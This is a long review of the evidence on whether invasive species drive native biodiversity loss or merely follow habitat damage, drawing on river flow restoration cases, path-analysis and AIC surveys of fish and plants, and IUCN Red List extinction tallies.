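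The best evidence for the Accord is that natives stayed dominant afterwards, even though five of the next eight years were drier than normal. But nobody surveyed a similar creek that had the floods without an accord, so it is hard to say how long the natives would have lasted without the Accord. The link between spring flow and the native share of fish was statistically significant at only two of the six sites.

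Alien fishes still dominate the creek from about 25 km down, where the water is slow and warm and the pools are large, as the designers of the Accord expected. At the lowest site, small, short-lived aliens such as mosquitofish declined, and other aliens, largemouth bass and bluegill, took over. One native, the Sacramento blackfish, disappeared from the lower sites for unknown reasons, although it tolerates warm, stagnant water well. The floods of the late 1990s presumably passed through this reach too, which suggests that floods do little lasting good where the habitat still favours aliens once the water drops.

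### Twenty-five years of surveys

Studies with longer records found that natives recovered upstream, but reached different conclusions about which part of the flow mattered. *Increasing stability of a native freshwater fish assemblage following flow rehabilitation* (Jacinto, Fangue and colleagues, 2023) extended the Putah record to 2017. The number of alien species fell at every site, though not always significantly, and native species came to outnumber alien ones at the three upper sites. Largemouth bass nearly disappeared from the upper creek. These changes lasted through the severe drought of 2012 to 2016, a harder test than the dry years of the earlier study.

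Of 108 correlations between year and the abundance of a single alien species at a site, 79 were negative, but only a handful passed a strict test of significance. Too few surveys were done before 2000 to separate the Accord's effect from the general trend. Recovery was strongest near the dam, where people had also done the most to repair the creek's physical habitat, so the change in flow may not explain all of the recovery.

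Chinook salmon came back to Putah Creek in about 2015. Most are strays from hatcheries, but *Early evidence for establishment of a Chinook salmon population* shows from chemical records in the fishes' ear bones that some had hatched in the creek and returned there to spawn.

Baruch, Yarnell and colleagues (2024), in *Mimicking functional elements of the natural flow regime*, tried to find out which parts of the flow mattered. They used surveys from 1993 to 2019 at the four upper sites, where the native share rose from an average of 53% to 93%, according to a summary by Yarnell, Baruch and colleagues. They modelled the risk that native fish as a group would decline by more than 80% in ten years. Three features of the flow had become more natural since the Accord: the size of the autumn pulse, the timing of the wet season and the length of the dry season. Each change was associated with a fall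 of at least 40% in the risk to native fish. The risk to non-native fish rose as the flow became more natural.

The model also linked higher summer flow to greater risk for natives. Before the dams, the creek shrank to a string of pools in summer, so a steady summer flow is unnatural and may help aliens persist. Jacinto and colleagues, however, thought cold summer water might be one of the main reasons the natives recovered. The surveys can't easily settle this, because several parts of the flow changed together in 2000. The model also left out the lower two sites, so its results apply only to the part of the creek where flow had already proved effective.

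### Martis Creek

If a natural flow regime were enough to suppress non-native fishes, they should be scarce in streams that already have one. Martis Creek, in the Sierra Nevada, has a nearly natural flow regime. Its dam leaks, so the operators store floodwater only temporarily, and the creek below rises and falls much as it would without a dam, except that the largest floods are smaller. Kiernan and Moyle (2012), in *Flows, droughts, and aliens*, report surveys of four sites there from 1979 to 2008.

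Native fish fell from 92% of the fish in 1980 to 2% by 1988. They partly recovered in the early 1990s but never returned to their earlier level. The main non-native species are brown trout and rainbow trout, which were introduced in the late nineteenth century and replaced the native cutthroat trout.

Non-native fishes made up a smaller share of the fish in years with higher flow and more spring floods, as at Putah Creek. The timing of floods mattered as well as their size. Brown trout spawn in autumn, so winter floods can scour their eggs out of the gravel, while spring floods destroy the young of most native species. In 1983, a dry winter followed by severe spring floods helped brown trout and hurt native fishes. But this rule often fails. In 1997, for example, brown trout were the most common fish even though there were six winter floods and none in spring.

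Rainbow trout, which spawn in spring like the cutthroat trout they replaced, increased over the 30 years. A natural flow regime favors fish suited to it, including some non-native species. The flow and habitat measurements left at least 62% of the variation in the fish community unexplained.

Flow also can't explain the differences along the creek. Moyle (2014) notes that natives dominate just below the dam in most years, while alien trout dominate the lowest reach, which is less than three kilometres away and gets much the same water.

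The record also shows that short studies can mislead. Researchers concluded after five years that the fish community was stable, and after ten that floods had switched it from native to alien dominance. Neither explanation fit the 30-year record well, and Putah Creek's nine years of surveys after the Accord are short by comparison.

Alien fish can also thrive in rivers with no large dam. Moyle, Crain and colleagues (2003) found them abundant in the Cosumnes, the largest river in its part of California without a major dam on its main channel. *Anomalous droughts, not invasion, decrease persistence of native fishes* found that over 15 years in a desert river, floods increased native fish and unusual droughts reduced them, while alien fish hardly responded to either. Using floods to remove alien fish may therefore work only on certain species in certain rivers.

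### Reservoirs as a source of new invaders

Improving the flow below a dam doesn't remove the alien fish above it. In 1998, green sunfish suddenly made up 34% of the fish at Putah Creek's top site, which natives normally dominate. They had probably washed down from the reservoir, though they may have bred in the creek. By the next year, after more high flows, they were down to 3%. In 2011, a restoration crew drained some deep pools about 4 km below the dam, and biologists inventoried two of them. Natives made up 97 to 98% of the fish, but ten alien species remained in small numbers. Kiernan and colleagues thought these could multiply again if the old flow returned.

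The same problem is now acute on the Colorado River. Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona, holds smallmouth bass, which prey on the humpback chub, a threatened native fish. For decades the dam kept the bass away from the chub in the Grand Canyon, but in 2022 biologists first found bass in the river below the dam. The bass live mostly in the top 14 metres of the lake. As the lake falls, this warm layer gets closer to the turbine intakes, according to the National Park Service. About half of the bass that go through the turbines survive (Fortune, 2026), and they can breed if the river below is warm enough.

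In 2024 the Bureau of Reclamation began mixing in cold water from deep in the lake. The Bureau's *Reclamation discontinues cold water releases from Glen Canyon Dam* reports that biologists then found no young bass below the dam, and there was no sign of spawning in 2025 either. The cold water had made the river unsuitable for breeding without anyone having to catch the fish.

However, the cold water bypasses the turbines, so releasing it reduces electricity generation. In August 2026, the Bureau of Reclamation decided against releasing any that year because hydropower was already under strain, the Associated Press (2026) reported. That spring, crews had found five smallmouth bass and abundant green sunfish and bluegill below the dam (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026). Managers have to keep the river unsuitable for these fish every year as long as the reservoir keeps supplying them.

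### After the Klamath dams came out

Taking a dam out removes the reservoir as well as the altered flow. In 2023 and 2024, crews demolished four hydroelectric dams on the Klamath River, in California and Oregon. The Salmonid Restoration Federation's *A River Reborn* (2026) includes a survey of the fish before, during and after the removal. The researchers identified species by traces of DNA in water samples from about 45 sites, including reference sites in watersheds the dams had not affected.

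In 2023 the stretch with the dams had more than four times as many alien fish species per site as nearby streams. By 2025 the difference was no longer significant. Across the whole project area, the average number of native species per site was about 28% higher than in 2023 (plausible range 2% to 60%). The fish community changed significantly in the stretch that had contained the dams, but the researchers detected no change elsewhere. Having those other sites for comparison makes the design stronger than Putah Creek's, because a wet year or a regional trend should have affected them too.

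The results cover only one year after the removal, and they are more reliable for the number of species than for the number of fish. Emptying a reservoir kills or flushes out many of the fish in it, and the alien species' share of the DNA fell while crews were draining the reservoirs. The Klamath project therefore also removed alien fish, although its purpose was to restore the river.

Salmon have attracted far more attention than the non-native fishes. Sonar near the site of the lowest dam counted about 7,700 Chinook in 2024 and 13,300 in 2025. They returned to 88% of their historical range within two seasons, according to CalTrout (2026), a conservation group that led the research. But the dams themselves had kept the salmon out, so their return is little evidence about whether non-native fishes harm natives.

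### Whether the alien fish were doing harm

Putah Creek shows that repairing a habitat can reduce invaders without anyone removing them directly. This is strong evidence that most of the creek's non-native fishes need something like the dam-altered flow to dominate its upper reaches, but weaker evidence about how they affected the native fishes.

The recovery fits both the passenger and the back-seat driver models. Natives may have recovered only because they had water to spawn in, or also because fewer alien fish were eating or competing with them. Biologists could test this by removing the aliens from part of the lowest reach, where the habitat is still poor. If natives then increased there, it would show that the aliens had been adding to the harm.

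Early research at Martis Creek suggested that brown trout suppressed native fish by eating them, but only under some flow conditions. In the desert river, by contrast, interactions between species mattered much less than flow.

Fossil Creek, in Arizona, comes closest to the missing test. A hydropower dam had diverted its water for almost a century, and alien bass and sunfish dominated it. When the operators restored the flow, managers also removed the alien fish from a large section. *Effects of Flow Restoration and Exotic Species Removal*, by Marks, Haden and colleagues, compares the two measures. In early results from the creek, native fish increased fiftyfold where flow was restored and alien fish were removed, and threefold where flow was restored to a section that alien fish had never invaded.

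That gap exaggerates the effect of removal, because the uninvaded section probably started with more native fish and so had less room for a large increase. But surveys and food-web studies from before the restoration had also indicated that bass and sunfish threatened the natives more than the loss of water did. Restoring the flow of Fossil Creek without removing the non-native fish would probably have brought back far fewer native fish.

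## Statistical surveys that try to separate invasion from habitat damage

Putah Creek and Fossil Creek are single streams, and the same changes might have different results elsewhere. Surveys can cover a whole region, including dammed rivers with few alien species and fairly intact rivers with many. With enough rivers of both kinds, researchers can estimate how much of the native decline is associated with each cause. The main surveys of freshwater fish do this with two statistical tools, path analysis and the Akaike criterion.

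### Direct and indirect paths

Path analysis starts from a causal diagram and estimates the strength of each arrow from the correlations between the things the arrows connect. A correlation of 0 means that two things have no straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together.

Suppose researchers survey 200 watersheds and find these correlations:

- dams and alien fish: 0.6
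- dams and native losses: 0.5
- alien fish and native losses: 0.62

They assume that dams increase alien fish, and that both dams and alien fish increase native losses. The strength of the arrow from aliens to losses comes from comparing equally dammed watersheds with different numbers of aliens. Here it is 0.5, so raising alien numbers by one standard deviation (a typical difference between watersheds) raises native losses by half a standard deviation. The arrow from dams to aliens has a strength of 0.6, and the one directly from dams to losses has a strength of 0.2.

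Dams therefore have a direct effect of 0.2 on native fish losses and an indirect effect, through the aliens, of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the product of the two arrows along that route. Together these make up the whole correlation of 0.5 between dams and losses. Of the 0.62 correlation between aliens and losses, 0.5 is the aliens' own effect, and the other 0.12 arises because dams increase both.

Researchers can test a simpler diagram by leaving out an arrow. In the passenger diagram, aliens have no effect on natives, so the two should be correlated only because of dams, at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The observed correlation is 0.62, so the passenger diagram fits badly. The driver diagram leaves out the direct arrow from dams to losses. It predicts a correlation of 0.37 between dams and losses, which is much closer to the observed 0.5 but still wrong. A low P-value counts against a diagram, because chance alone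 would rarely produce so large a mismatch if the diagram were correct.

### The Akaike criterion

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares models by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. The penalty is necessary because adding a predictor never makes the fit worse, and nearly always improves it slightly, even if the predictor is irrelevant. The formula is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

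where k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the observed data. Lower scores are better, and only the differences between scores matter.

Suppose a model that predicts native losses from alien species alone has the best score. A model with both aliens and dams scores 2 points worse, a model with dams alone scores 8 points worse, and a model with neither is too far behind to matter. Researchers convert each model's difference from the best score, Δ, into a weight proportional to e^(−Δ/2), which gives the three models weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. They then add up the weights of the models that include each predictor. The total is 0.99 for aliens and 0.28 for dams.

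Dams score 0.28 even though adding them to the model with aliens did not improve the fit: the 2-point difference is exactly the penalty for one extra quantity. When researchers compare every combination of predictors, even a useless predictor scores at least 0.27. A high score shows that a predictor helps to predict the outcome, but not whether or how it causes the outcome.

### California's watersheds

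Light and Marchetti (2007), in *Distinguishing Between Invasions and Habitat Changes as Drivers of Diversity Loss*, used both tools to try to explain how many native fish species were extinct or at risk in each of a set of watersheds across California. Apart from the number of native species originally present, the best single predictor was the number of alien fish species. But as a group, models that included dams and water diversions ranked slightly higher than models that included alien species.

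The path analysis more clearly supported alien fish as drivers of native decline. The best-fitting diagram was the driver model, which had no direct arrow from habitat change to native decline. Dams, diversions and urban development harmed native fish mainly by supporting alien ones.

These two results are not fully consistent. If dams harm natives only through alien fish, information about dams should add little once a model includes the aliens. One possible explanation is that the number of alien species is a crude measure of invasion. A watershed with three alien species might have a few hundred alien fish or several million, and the extent of damming may indicate their abundance better than the species count does. Another is that dams also do some direct harm, but too little for the path analysis to detect.

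An earlier California study, *Fish invasions in California watersheds* (Marchetti, Light and colleagues, 2004), examined the link from habitat change to alien species. Urban development, small water diversions, aqueducts and agriculture best predicted where alien fish species were numerous. Deliberately stocked species were strongly associated with dams. This supports the first half of the indirect path, though people may also release more fish where they live and build.

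### The Guadiana basin

Hermoso and colleagues worked at a finer scale, in a river basin in Spain and Portugal with 88 large reservoirs and more than 200 small ones. They caught fish at 170 sites in the springs of 2002, 2005 and 2006. The sites ranged from nearly pristine to badly degraded, and some had good habitat but many alien fish, which helps separate the effects of invasion from those of habitat damage.

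They measured native decline by the number of native species and by an index of biotic integrity, which compares the native species at a site with those expected at similar sites in good condition. The index accounts for small headwater streams naturally having fewer species than large rivers.

Alien abundance was the most reliable available predictor of both biotic integrity and the number of native species, with an Akaike weight of 1.00 for each. The other predictors of biotic integrity had weights of 0.37 or 0.38, not far above the minimum. But the best models explained only about 13% of the variation in biotic integrity and 17% of the variation in the number of native species.

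The path analysis rejected the passenger model for both biotic integrity and the number of native species. The driver model fitted biotic integrity (P = 0.15) but not the number of native species (P = 0.03), which only the full model, with direct effects of both alien species and habitat, fitted adequately. General habitat degradation had a significant direct effect on the number of native species. Hermoso and colleagues suspected that this effect reflected natural differences between upstream and downstream sites, because it disappeared when they used the index of biotic integrity, which adjusts for those differences.

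They also tested whether degradation increases the harm done by each alien fish (the per-capita effect). If it does, natives should decline more steeply with alien abundance at degraded sites than at good ones. The slopes were about the same, so the aliens seemed to do more harm only where there were more of them. However, the test split the sites into four groups of about 42, so it could have missed a moderate difference in slope.

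Alien species were more abundant downstream and near reservoirs, where the water is more stable, but not at sites with more pollution, farming or damaged riverbanks. Hermoso and colleagues concluded that habitat degradation played no active role in native decline. But they analysed reservoirs separately from degradation, and a reservoir is a drastic change to a river. If reservoirs count as habitat damage, the result is much like the Californian one, in that reservoirs harm native species by supporting alien ones.

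### Surveys that point to habitat

The same method gives different results in different regions. *Regional differences in the drivers of freshwater fish diversity loss* (Light 2007) compared California with Pennsylvania and with North America as a whole. The driver pattern held for the continent, but more weakly than in California. In Pennsylvania, preliminary results supported the passenger model. Light suggested that alien fish may drive losses mainly in the west, so results from California may not apply to eastern rivers.

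Results can differ even within California. Novak, Moore and Leidy (2011), in *Nestedness patterns and the dual nature of community reassembly in California streams*, analysed 256 sites on streams that flow into San Francisco Bay. They studied whether the species at sites with fewer species were a subset of those at sites with more, a pattern that can suggest which sites lose species first. On their scale, human disturbance had a total effect of 4.8 on this pattern among native species, while the number of alien species had only a weak effect. They used a different diagram, a different measure of decline and much smaller sites than Light and Marchetti, any of which could explain the disagreement.

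Rare plants in New England are another contrary case. *Patterns of Plant Invasions at Sites with Rare Plant Species* (Farnsworth 2004) covers 820 populations of 81 rare species. Invasive plants were present at only 10.4% of the populations, though 47% of the species had at least one invaded population. Farnsworth paired invaded populations with nearby uninvaded ones of the same species. The invaded populations declined somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07).

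The best predictors of decline were habitat, especially old fields and the land along railways and power lines, and a starting population of fewer than 14 plants. Knowing whether a population was invaded did not improve the prediction. But Farnsworth left out populations that had died out, so any that invaders had eliminated would be missing from the analysis. The records contain no case of a local extinction attributed directly to an invader, however. Invasive plants also tended to grow in the same kinds of habitat where rare plants declined, so some of the harm done by invaders could look like an effect of the habitat.

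The largest survey also favours the passenger model. Goossens, Ledergerber and colleagues (2026), in *Passengers, not drivers of change*, analysed more than half a million vegetation plots across Europe. Plots with a small amount of an alien plant had fewer species than plots with a similar amount of a native one. Goossens and colleagues inferred that the habitat had already deteriorated, because a few alien plants are unlikely to have crowded out many others. At higher cover, alien and native plants did not differ significantly in their association with species numbers. Human pressures explained most of the reduction in species. Plants from elsewhere in Europe explained 0.9% of the variation in native species, and plants from outside Europe 1.9%.

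These percentages show that alien plants account for little of the difference between European plots overall, but they don't show that the plants are harmless where they dominate. Suppose plots have an average of 20 native species, with a standard deviation of 10, and an alien plant halves the number in one plot out of 50. The alien plant would explain only about 1.9% of the variation across all the plots, despite eliminating an average of ten species from those it dominated. An alien plant also isn't harmless just because a dominant native has a similar effect.

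### What the diagram assumes

Path analysis can reject some diagrams, but several diagrams can fit the same data equally well. In the example with 200 watersheds, the arrow between aliens and native losses could run the other way, if losing native fish leaves room for aliens. The same three correlations then give an effect of 0.5 from dams to native losses, 0.43 from native losses to aliens, and 0.39 from dams to aliens. This diagram, in which aliens do no harm, also fits the data perfectly.

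Determining whether invaders cause native decline or native decline lets invaders in requires other evidence, such as removal experiments or records of which change came first. The second explanation is possible, since native ants in the Florida forest stopped young fire ant colonies from surviving. It looks less likely for Californian fish, because Marchetti and colleagues found the most alien species in the watersheds with the most native ones.

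A diagram can also leave out a cause. Hermoso and colleagues could not measure how much water farmers took from each stretch of river, and acknowledged that summer drying could strongly affect both native and alien fish. This gap is serious because water diversions were among the variables that ranked highly in California.

### Causes measured well and badly

Even if the diagram is right, the analysis tends to overestimate the effect of the cause that researchers measured best. Suppose alien fish are passengers, and habitat damage has a correlation of 0.8 with both alien abundance and native losses. Aliens and losses then have a correlation of 0.64, although neither affects the other. If researchers measured the damage perfectly, they would find that the aliens had no effect. But if their index of damage has a correlation of only 0.5 with the real damage, the aliens will look like the main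 driver, with an estimated effect of 0.57 compared with 0.17 for damage.

This could have happened in the Guadiana. Hermoso and colleagues counted the alien fish directly but summarised pollution, land use and riverbank condition in two scores, which captured 57% of the variation in those measurements.

Poor measurement of the invader has the opposite effect. *Development of a Trait‐Based Risk Assessment to Minimise the Impacts of Trout* describes Canning's analysis of places where New Zealand's native fish would be expected to live but are missing. Nutrient levels, dams and the loss of streamside vegetation were the most important factors, and introduced trout explained only a small proportion of the absences. But the analysis recorded only whether each species was present, so a native population that trout had reduced from thousands to dozens would have counted as no loss.

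### One moment in time

Most of these surveys compare different places at about the same time and treat the differences as change over time. Suppose a dam eliminated a native fish in 1960 and bass arrived in 1990. A survey in 2005 would find bass and no native fish, the same result as if the bass had eaten the native fish. Novak and colleagues warned that such snapshots can obscure the real causes, and said their own estimates should be treated as hypotheses for further study. Farnsworth had observations over several years for only 16% of cases. A snapshot can also underestimate the harm from a recent invader, since invasive plants tend to reduce native diversity more over time.

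Repeated surveys can show which change came first. *Diverging fish biodiversity trends in cold and warm rivers and streams* (Rumschlag et al., 2025) tracks fish communities in the United States over 27 years. Local communities deteriorated faster where warming and introduced fish acted together. In warm streams, the number of species rose by 15.6%, while small, opportunistic fish replaced large ones and the fish communities of different streams became more alike. Counting species alone would have made these streams look healthier. Even a long record can't rule out unmeasured causes, because streams didn't warm or receive new fish at random.

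*The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (Peh and Bird, 2026) recommends structural equation modelling, a form of path analysis, to separate the effects of invaders on threatened species from those of other threats. It calls for data on the abundance of invaders and native populations, and for models that account for similarities between neighbouring sites and between years. Otherwise, several sites on one river can count as independent evidence even though they mostly repeat the same information.

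### The direct cause and the cause to fix

If Light and Marchetti are right, alien fish are the direct cause of native decline in California, but dams may still be the best thing to fix. "Direct" means only that the diagram shows no other factor between alien fish and native decline. Even if a dam harms native fish only through its effect on alien fish, changing how it releases water could prevent that harm.

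In the example with 200 watersheds, aliens and dams have the same total effect on native losses, 0.5. The effect of aliens is all direct, while dams have a direct effect of 0.2 and add 0.3 through the aliens. Ranking the causes by direct effect alone would therefore put aliens far ahead. If the diagram is right, reducing either cause by one standard deviation would reduce native losses by the same amount, so the better choice would depend on which reduction is cheaper and more likely to last.

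The statistical link between dams and alien fish reflects how dammed and undammed rivers differ now. Surveys therefore can't show what happens after people change the flow, as they did at Putah Creek, or whether any effect would last. Hermoso and colleagues identified alien fish as the main driver, yet they recommended restoring natural flows and stopping alien fish from spreading out of reservoirs where eradication is not feasible.

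## How extinction records assign blame to invaders

Once a species is globally extinct, researchers can't compare its invaded and uninvaded sites, or remove the invader to see whether the species returns. Evidence about the causes of these extinctions therefore comes largely from specialists' judgements, often made decades later. Most tallies use the judgements in the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List of Threatened Species.

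Red List assessors write an account of each species and can also choose threats from a standard list of codes. *The IUCN Red List and invasive alien species* (Smith 2020) sets out the scheme, which has 12 categories. One of them, "biological resource use", includes hunting and logging, and a subcategory of another covers invasive alien species. Assessors can choose several threats for one species, and each counts equally in the tallies, whether it killed nearly all the animals or only a few.

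### The 2004 count and the 2005 recount

In *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, Gurevitch and Padilla examined the causes of extinction coded in the 2003 Red List. The list coded alien species as a cause for fewer than 2% of the 762 species that human activity had driven extinct in the past few hundred years. They concluded that nobody had yet shown invaders to be a general and primary cause of extinction.

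Clavero and García-Berthou replied that the 2% figure mostly reflected missing codes. Assessors had coded the threats for only 39 of the 762 species, and for none of the 129 extinct birds, although many of those are among the best-documented extinctions. For example, the written account of the robust white-eye, a bird of Lord Howe Island, off Australia, describes it as common until 1918 and then wiped out after black rats arrived, but a search of the codes would miss it. The 2% figure came from ten species, all plants, which make up 26% of the 39 species with codes.

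Clavero and García-Berthou then read the accounts of all 680 extinct animals and found a cause for 170. Invaders were among the causes for 91 of these and the only cause for 34.

The share of extinctions attributed to invaders depends on which extinctions are counted. Invaders contributed to 54% of the extinctions with a known cause, but to only 13% of all 680. They were the only known cause of 20% of the explained extinctions and 5% of the total. Taking 13% as the true share means assuming that invaders had no part in any unexplained extinction, which is almost certainly wrong. Taking 54% means assuming that the 510 unexplained extinctions had much the same causes as the explained ones, which nobody can check. The true share is 13% if invaders contributed to none of the 510 and 88% if they contributed to all of them.

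Clavero and García-Berthou found a cause of extinction for 25% of the animals. Even specialists have mistaken this figure for the share of extinctions linked to invaders, as Peh and Bird do when they write that the recount raised that share from 2% to 25%.

The recount also put invaders only slightly ahead of the other main causes. The accounts cited habitat destruction for 82 species and hunting or gathering for 77. The three totals add up to 250 for 170 species, which means that many species had more than one cited cause. Invaders were cited most often, but the counts don't measure how much harm each cause did.

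Gurevitch and Padilla's wider argument, which did not depend on the 2% figure, was that an alien species found alongside a declining native might be a main cause, a contributor, "the final nail in the coffin or merely the bouquet at the funeral". They also examined 930 species in the United States that an earlier study had listed as threatened by aliens, and found that each faced 2.5 kinds of threat on average. Of the 602 plants, only 4% were threatened by alien plants but not also by livestock, feral pigs, other alien plant-eaters or direct habitat damage. They argued that this share should be higher if competition from alien plants were a primary cause of decline.

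This last inference is weak. When plants face an average of 2.6 kinds of threat, even the most harmful threat will rarely occur alone. But the figures do show how little the lists can establish. Invasive plants, livestock and feral pigs were all listed as threats to *Xylosma crenatum*, a Hawaiian tree with fewer than 20 individuals left at the time, but the list didn't show which mattered most.

The count also depends on which animals qualify as invaders. Gurevitch and Padilla left out domestic livestock because people usually control where they live and how many there are. Smith's later tally includes goats, pigs and sheep, which assessors linked to 25, 22 and 7 extinctions, respectively. Someone who regards grazing as habitat damage could use the same evidence to attribute some of these extinctions to habitat damage instead of invaders.

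### Zebra mussels and lost populations

Gurevitch and Padilla used the zebra mussel to show how easily an invader could be blamed too much. It reached North America in the mid-1980s, when native freshwater mussels had already been declining for decades. People had diverted and polluted their rivers, harvested their shells to make buttons, and depleted the fish their larvae need as hosts. Ricciardi (1998), in *Impending extinctions of freshwater mussels*, likewise blamed environmental degradation for the earlier losses. About 12% of the 297 native species were presumed extinct, and another 60% were threatened. No species had died out because of zebra mussels, so Gurevitch and Padilla considered the invader's role unclear.

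But an invader can greatly speed up a decline that it did not start. In his 2004 reply, Ricciardi cited modelling which suggested that dense zebra mussel colonies had made local extinctions of native mussels ten times as frequent. Researchers had also marked native mussels and searched for them later. Most natives survived from year to year where zebra mussels were scarce or absent, but survival fell quickly as zebra mussels became denser, even among sites in the same habitat. A passenger would not produce that pattern unless something else that kills native mussels happened to increase along with it.

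Suppose a native mussel has 200 populations and loses one a year to dams and pollution. It would die out in 200 years. If zebra mussels raised the losses to ten a year, it would die out in 20. After 19 years, 190 populations would be gone, 171 of them because of the zebra mussels, but the species would not yet appear in a tally of global extinctions. Ricciardi therefore wanted researchers to count lost populations as well as lost species.

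IPBES's *Messages from the summary for policymakers* reports that at least 218 invasive species have caused 1,215 documented local extinctions. That is far more than the number of global extinctions linked to invaders, but without similar counts for dams and farming, we can't tell whether invaders matter more. Local extinctions, like global ones, can also be blamed on the wrong cause.

Gurevitch and Padilla's other example was the Nile perch, a large predatory fish introduced to Lake Victoria in the mid-twentieth century. Biologists often blame it for the loss of the lake's native cichlids, but these had probably begun to decline in the 1920s, as railways, erosion and damage to the shore changed the lake. Later, nutrient pollution reduced visibility in the water from 8 metres to 1.5, and low oxygen killed many fish. Gurevitch and Padilla pointed out that removing the perch would not solve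 these problems. But an earlier decline in native species does not make the perch or the zebra mussel harmless.

### Later tallies

Assessors have since recorded causes for many more extinctions. The 2017 Red List had 935 plants and animals that were extinct or survived only in captivity, and 461 of them still had no recorded cause. Alien species were among the causes for 300 and the only cause for 126.

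Smith used the 2016 edition but counted only groups in which assessors had examined every species, such as birds, mammals, amphibians and conifers. This avoids the bias from specialists assessing the species they are already worried about. Alien species contributed to 165 of the 291 extinctions in these groups, or 57%, and were the only recorded cause of 16%. Biological resource use came second, at 46%. However, the rule excludes land snails, and therefore most of the harm done by the rosy wolfsnail. This predatory snail was linked to 43 extinctions across the whole Red List, behind only rats (95) and cats (73).

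The best-known recent figures come from the intergovernmental body IPBES. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) states that invaders contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only driver in 16%. IPBES rates both figures "established but incomplete". The Red List gives a share close to 60% when species without a recorded cause are excluded, but about a third when they are included. The 60% therefore probably describes a better-documented subset of recorded extinctions.

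Peh and Bird used the 2023 edition and a stricter rule, counting an invader as the sole cause only if the account treated its role as confirmed or highly likely. Only 84 of 981 extinctions met this rule, fewer than the 126 in the 2017 edition, although the list had grown. They attribute the 66% of extinctions not linked to invaders to other factors, but many of those species probably have no known cause of extinction.

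The table shows how much the share depends on which extinctions are counted.

| Red List edition and species counted | Extinctions | Invaders contributed | Invaders the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, all animals | 680 | 13% | 5% |
| 2003, animals with a known cause | 170 | 54% | 20% |
| 2016, fully assessed groups | 291 | 57% | 16% |
| 2017, all plants and animals | 935 | 32% | 13% |
| 2017, those with a recorded cause | 474 | 63% | 27% |
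| 2023, all plants and animals | 981 | 34% | 9% |

The tallies differ mostly because they use different denominators and different rules for counting invaders as a cause. Those that use the same denominator and count every extinction to which invaders contributed agree fairly well, except for the 2003 edition, in which many causes are missing. They are not independent, though, because they all rely on the same assessors, whose errors of judgement would appear in every row.

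### Past extinctions and present threats

Most extinctions caused by invaders have been on islands. Of the extinctions that Peh and Bird attribute to invaders alone, 91% were on islands and 51% were of molluscs. Many of these molluscs were *Partula* snails and their relatives, which lived on Pacific islands. People introduced the rosy wolfsnail there to control another alien, the giant African land snail, and the wolfsnail wiped out 51 native species in less than ten years.

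Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona examined 912 extinctions from the past 500 years. Stolte (2025) reports in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* that invaders were the most frequent cause on islands, while habitat loss was the most important cause on continents. Nearly two-thirds of the extinct species lived on islands, and three-quarters of the continental extinctions were in fresh water, according to Butler Nature's *What a new analysis of extinction data tells us about the state* (2025).

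Most species now at risk live on mainlands and face habitat destruction. Saban and Wiens therefore warn against using past extinctions to predict future ones. In Smith's figures, invaders contributed to 57% of the extinctions but affect only 25.5% of threatened species, while agriculture contributed to 22% of the extinctions and affects 63.5% of threatened species. Even the 25.5% may be too high, because assessors gave all the threatened reef-building corals the same list of possible threats, which included an invasive predator.

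Assessors could still be right about the past despite this contrast, because rats and cats may already have eliminated the island species least able to survive them, leaving fewer for invaders to threaten now. Saban and Wiens also found that extinctions peaked about a century ago. The later slowdown may partly reflect conservation work and partly which places and species scientists have studied.

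Some of the harm from invaders may not have appeared yet. Peh and Bird point out that a plant species can survive for decades as old trees or buried seed after it stops reproducing successfully. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for the extinctions that will eventually follow. Nobody knows how large the debt from plant invasions is, so the small number of plant species known to have died out because of invaders is weak evidence that few will.

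### Foxes, cats and Australia's mammals

Australia has lost at least 40 mammal species since the British colonised it in 1788, more than a third of the world's modern mammal extinctions. Colonists brought cats in 1788 and foxes in the 1870s, and most conservation biologists regard these two predators as the main cause.

Wallach and Lundgren (2025) argued in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* that this consensus rests on expert opinion. All seven earlier reviews they found relied on experts' ratings or on the Red List. They then looked for the underlying evidence in three ways.

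First, they compared the last confirmed records of 164 lost populations with estimates of when the predators arrived. Of the losses blamed on foxes, 35% had a last record that predated the earliest estimate of foxes' arrival in that area, and another 8% were too uncertain to place. For cats, the figures were 1% and 18%. Next, they collected 331 studies of threatened species. For about three-quarters of the species said to be threatened by foxes, and four-fifths of those said to be threatened by cats, no study with data on both predator and prey populations supported the claim. Finally, they combined 45 datasets on 14 species. Native mammals were scarcer in places with more foxes, but did not decline measurably as foxes increased over time. The data showed no such relationship for cats. They concluded that the causes of some of the extinctions are unknown.

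Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026) rejected all of this in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*. They argued that the date when a scientist last recorded a species in the remote desert is weak evidence of when it died out. First Nations people who lived there often remembered species surviving much later, but only 9 of the 178 dates in Wallach and Lundgren's data came from them. Predators may also have arrived before anyone recorded them. Both errors would make losses seem to come before the predators when they came after.

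Woinarski and colleagues reanalysed the same dates and found that the last record came an average of 41 years after cats arrived and 4 years after foxes arrived, though the range for foxes included zero. They suggest that cats had already eliminated some populations before foxes came, and that foxes eliminated others almost at once. Both explanations are possible, but the dates alone cannot confirm either.

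The two sides' dates for cats differ less than their conclusions suggest. Wallach and Lundgren themselves placed only about 1% of the losses before cats arrived. But cats came with the first colonists, and in many places sheep, rabbits, land clearing and changes in burning followed. Cats or any of these later changes could have caused a loss that came 41 years after cats arrived.

Woinarski and colleagues also object to using correlations between predators and prey. In the Australian desert, rain increases both, so their numbers can rise together even if the predators are doing serious harm. And the species most vulnerable to cats and foxes may already be gone, leaving only the more resistant ones to study.

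Islands and fences provide much better evidence. The burrowing bettong, a small relative of the kangaroos, once lived across more than a million square kilometres of the mainland. It died out on the mainland but survived on islands without cats or foxes. The desert bettong, a related species with no island populations, is extinct. Woinarski and colleagues list three more such pairs. Cats and foxes had spread across these species' entire mainland ranges, while the other suspected causes varied greatly from place to place.

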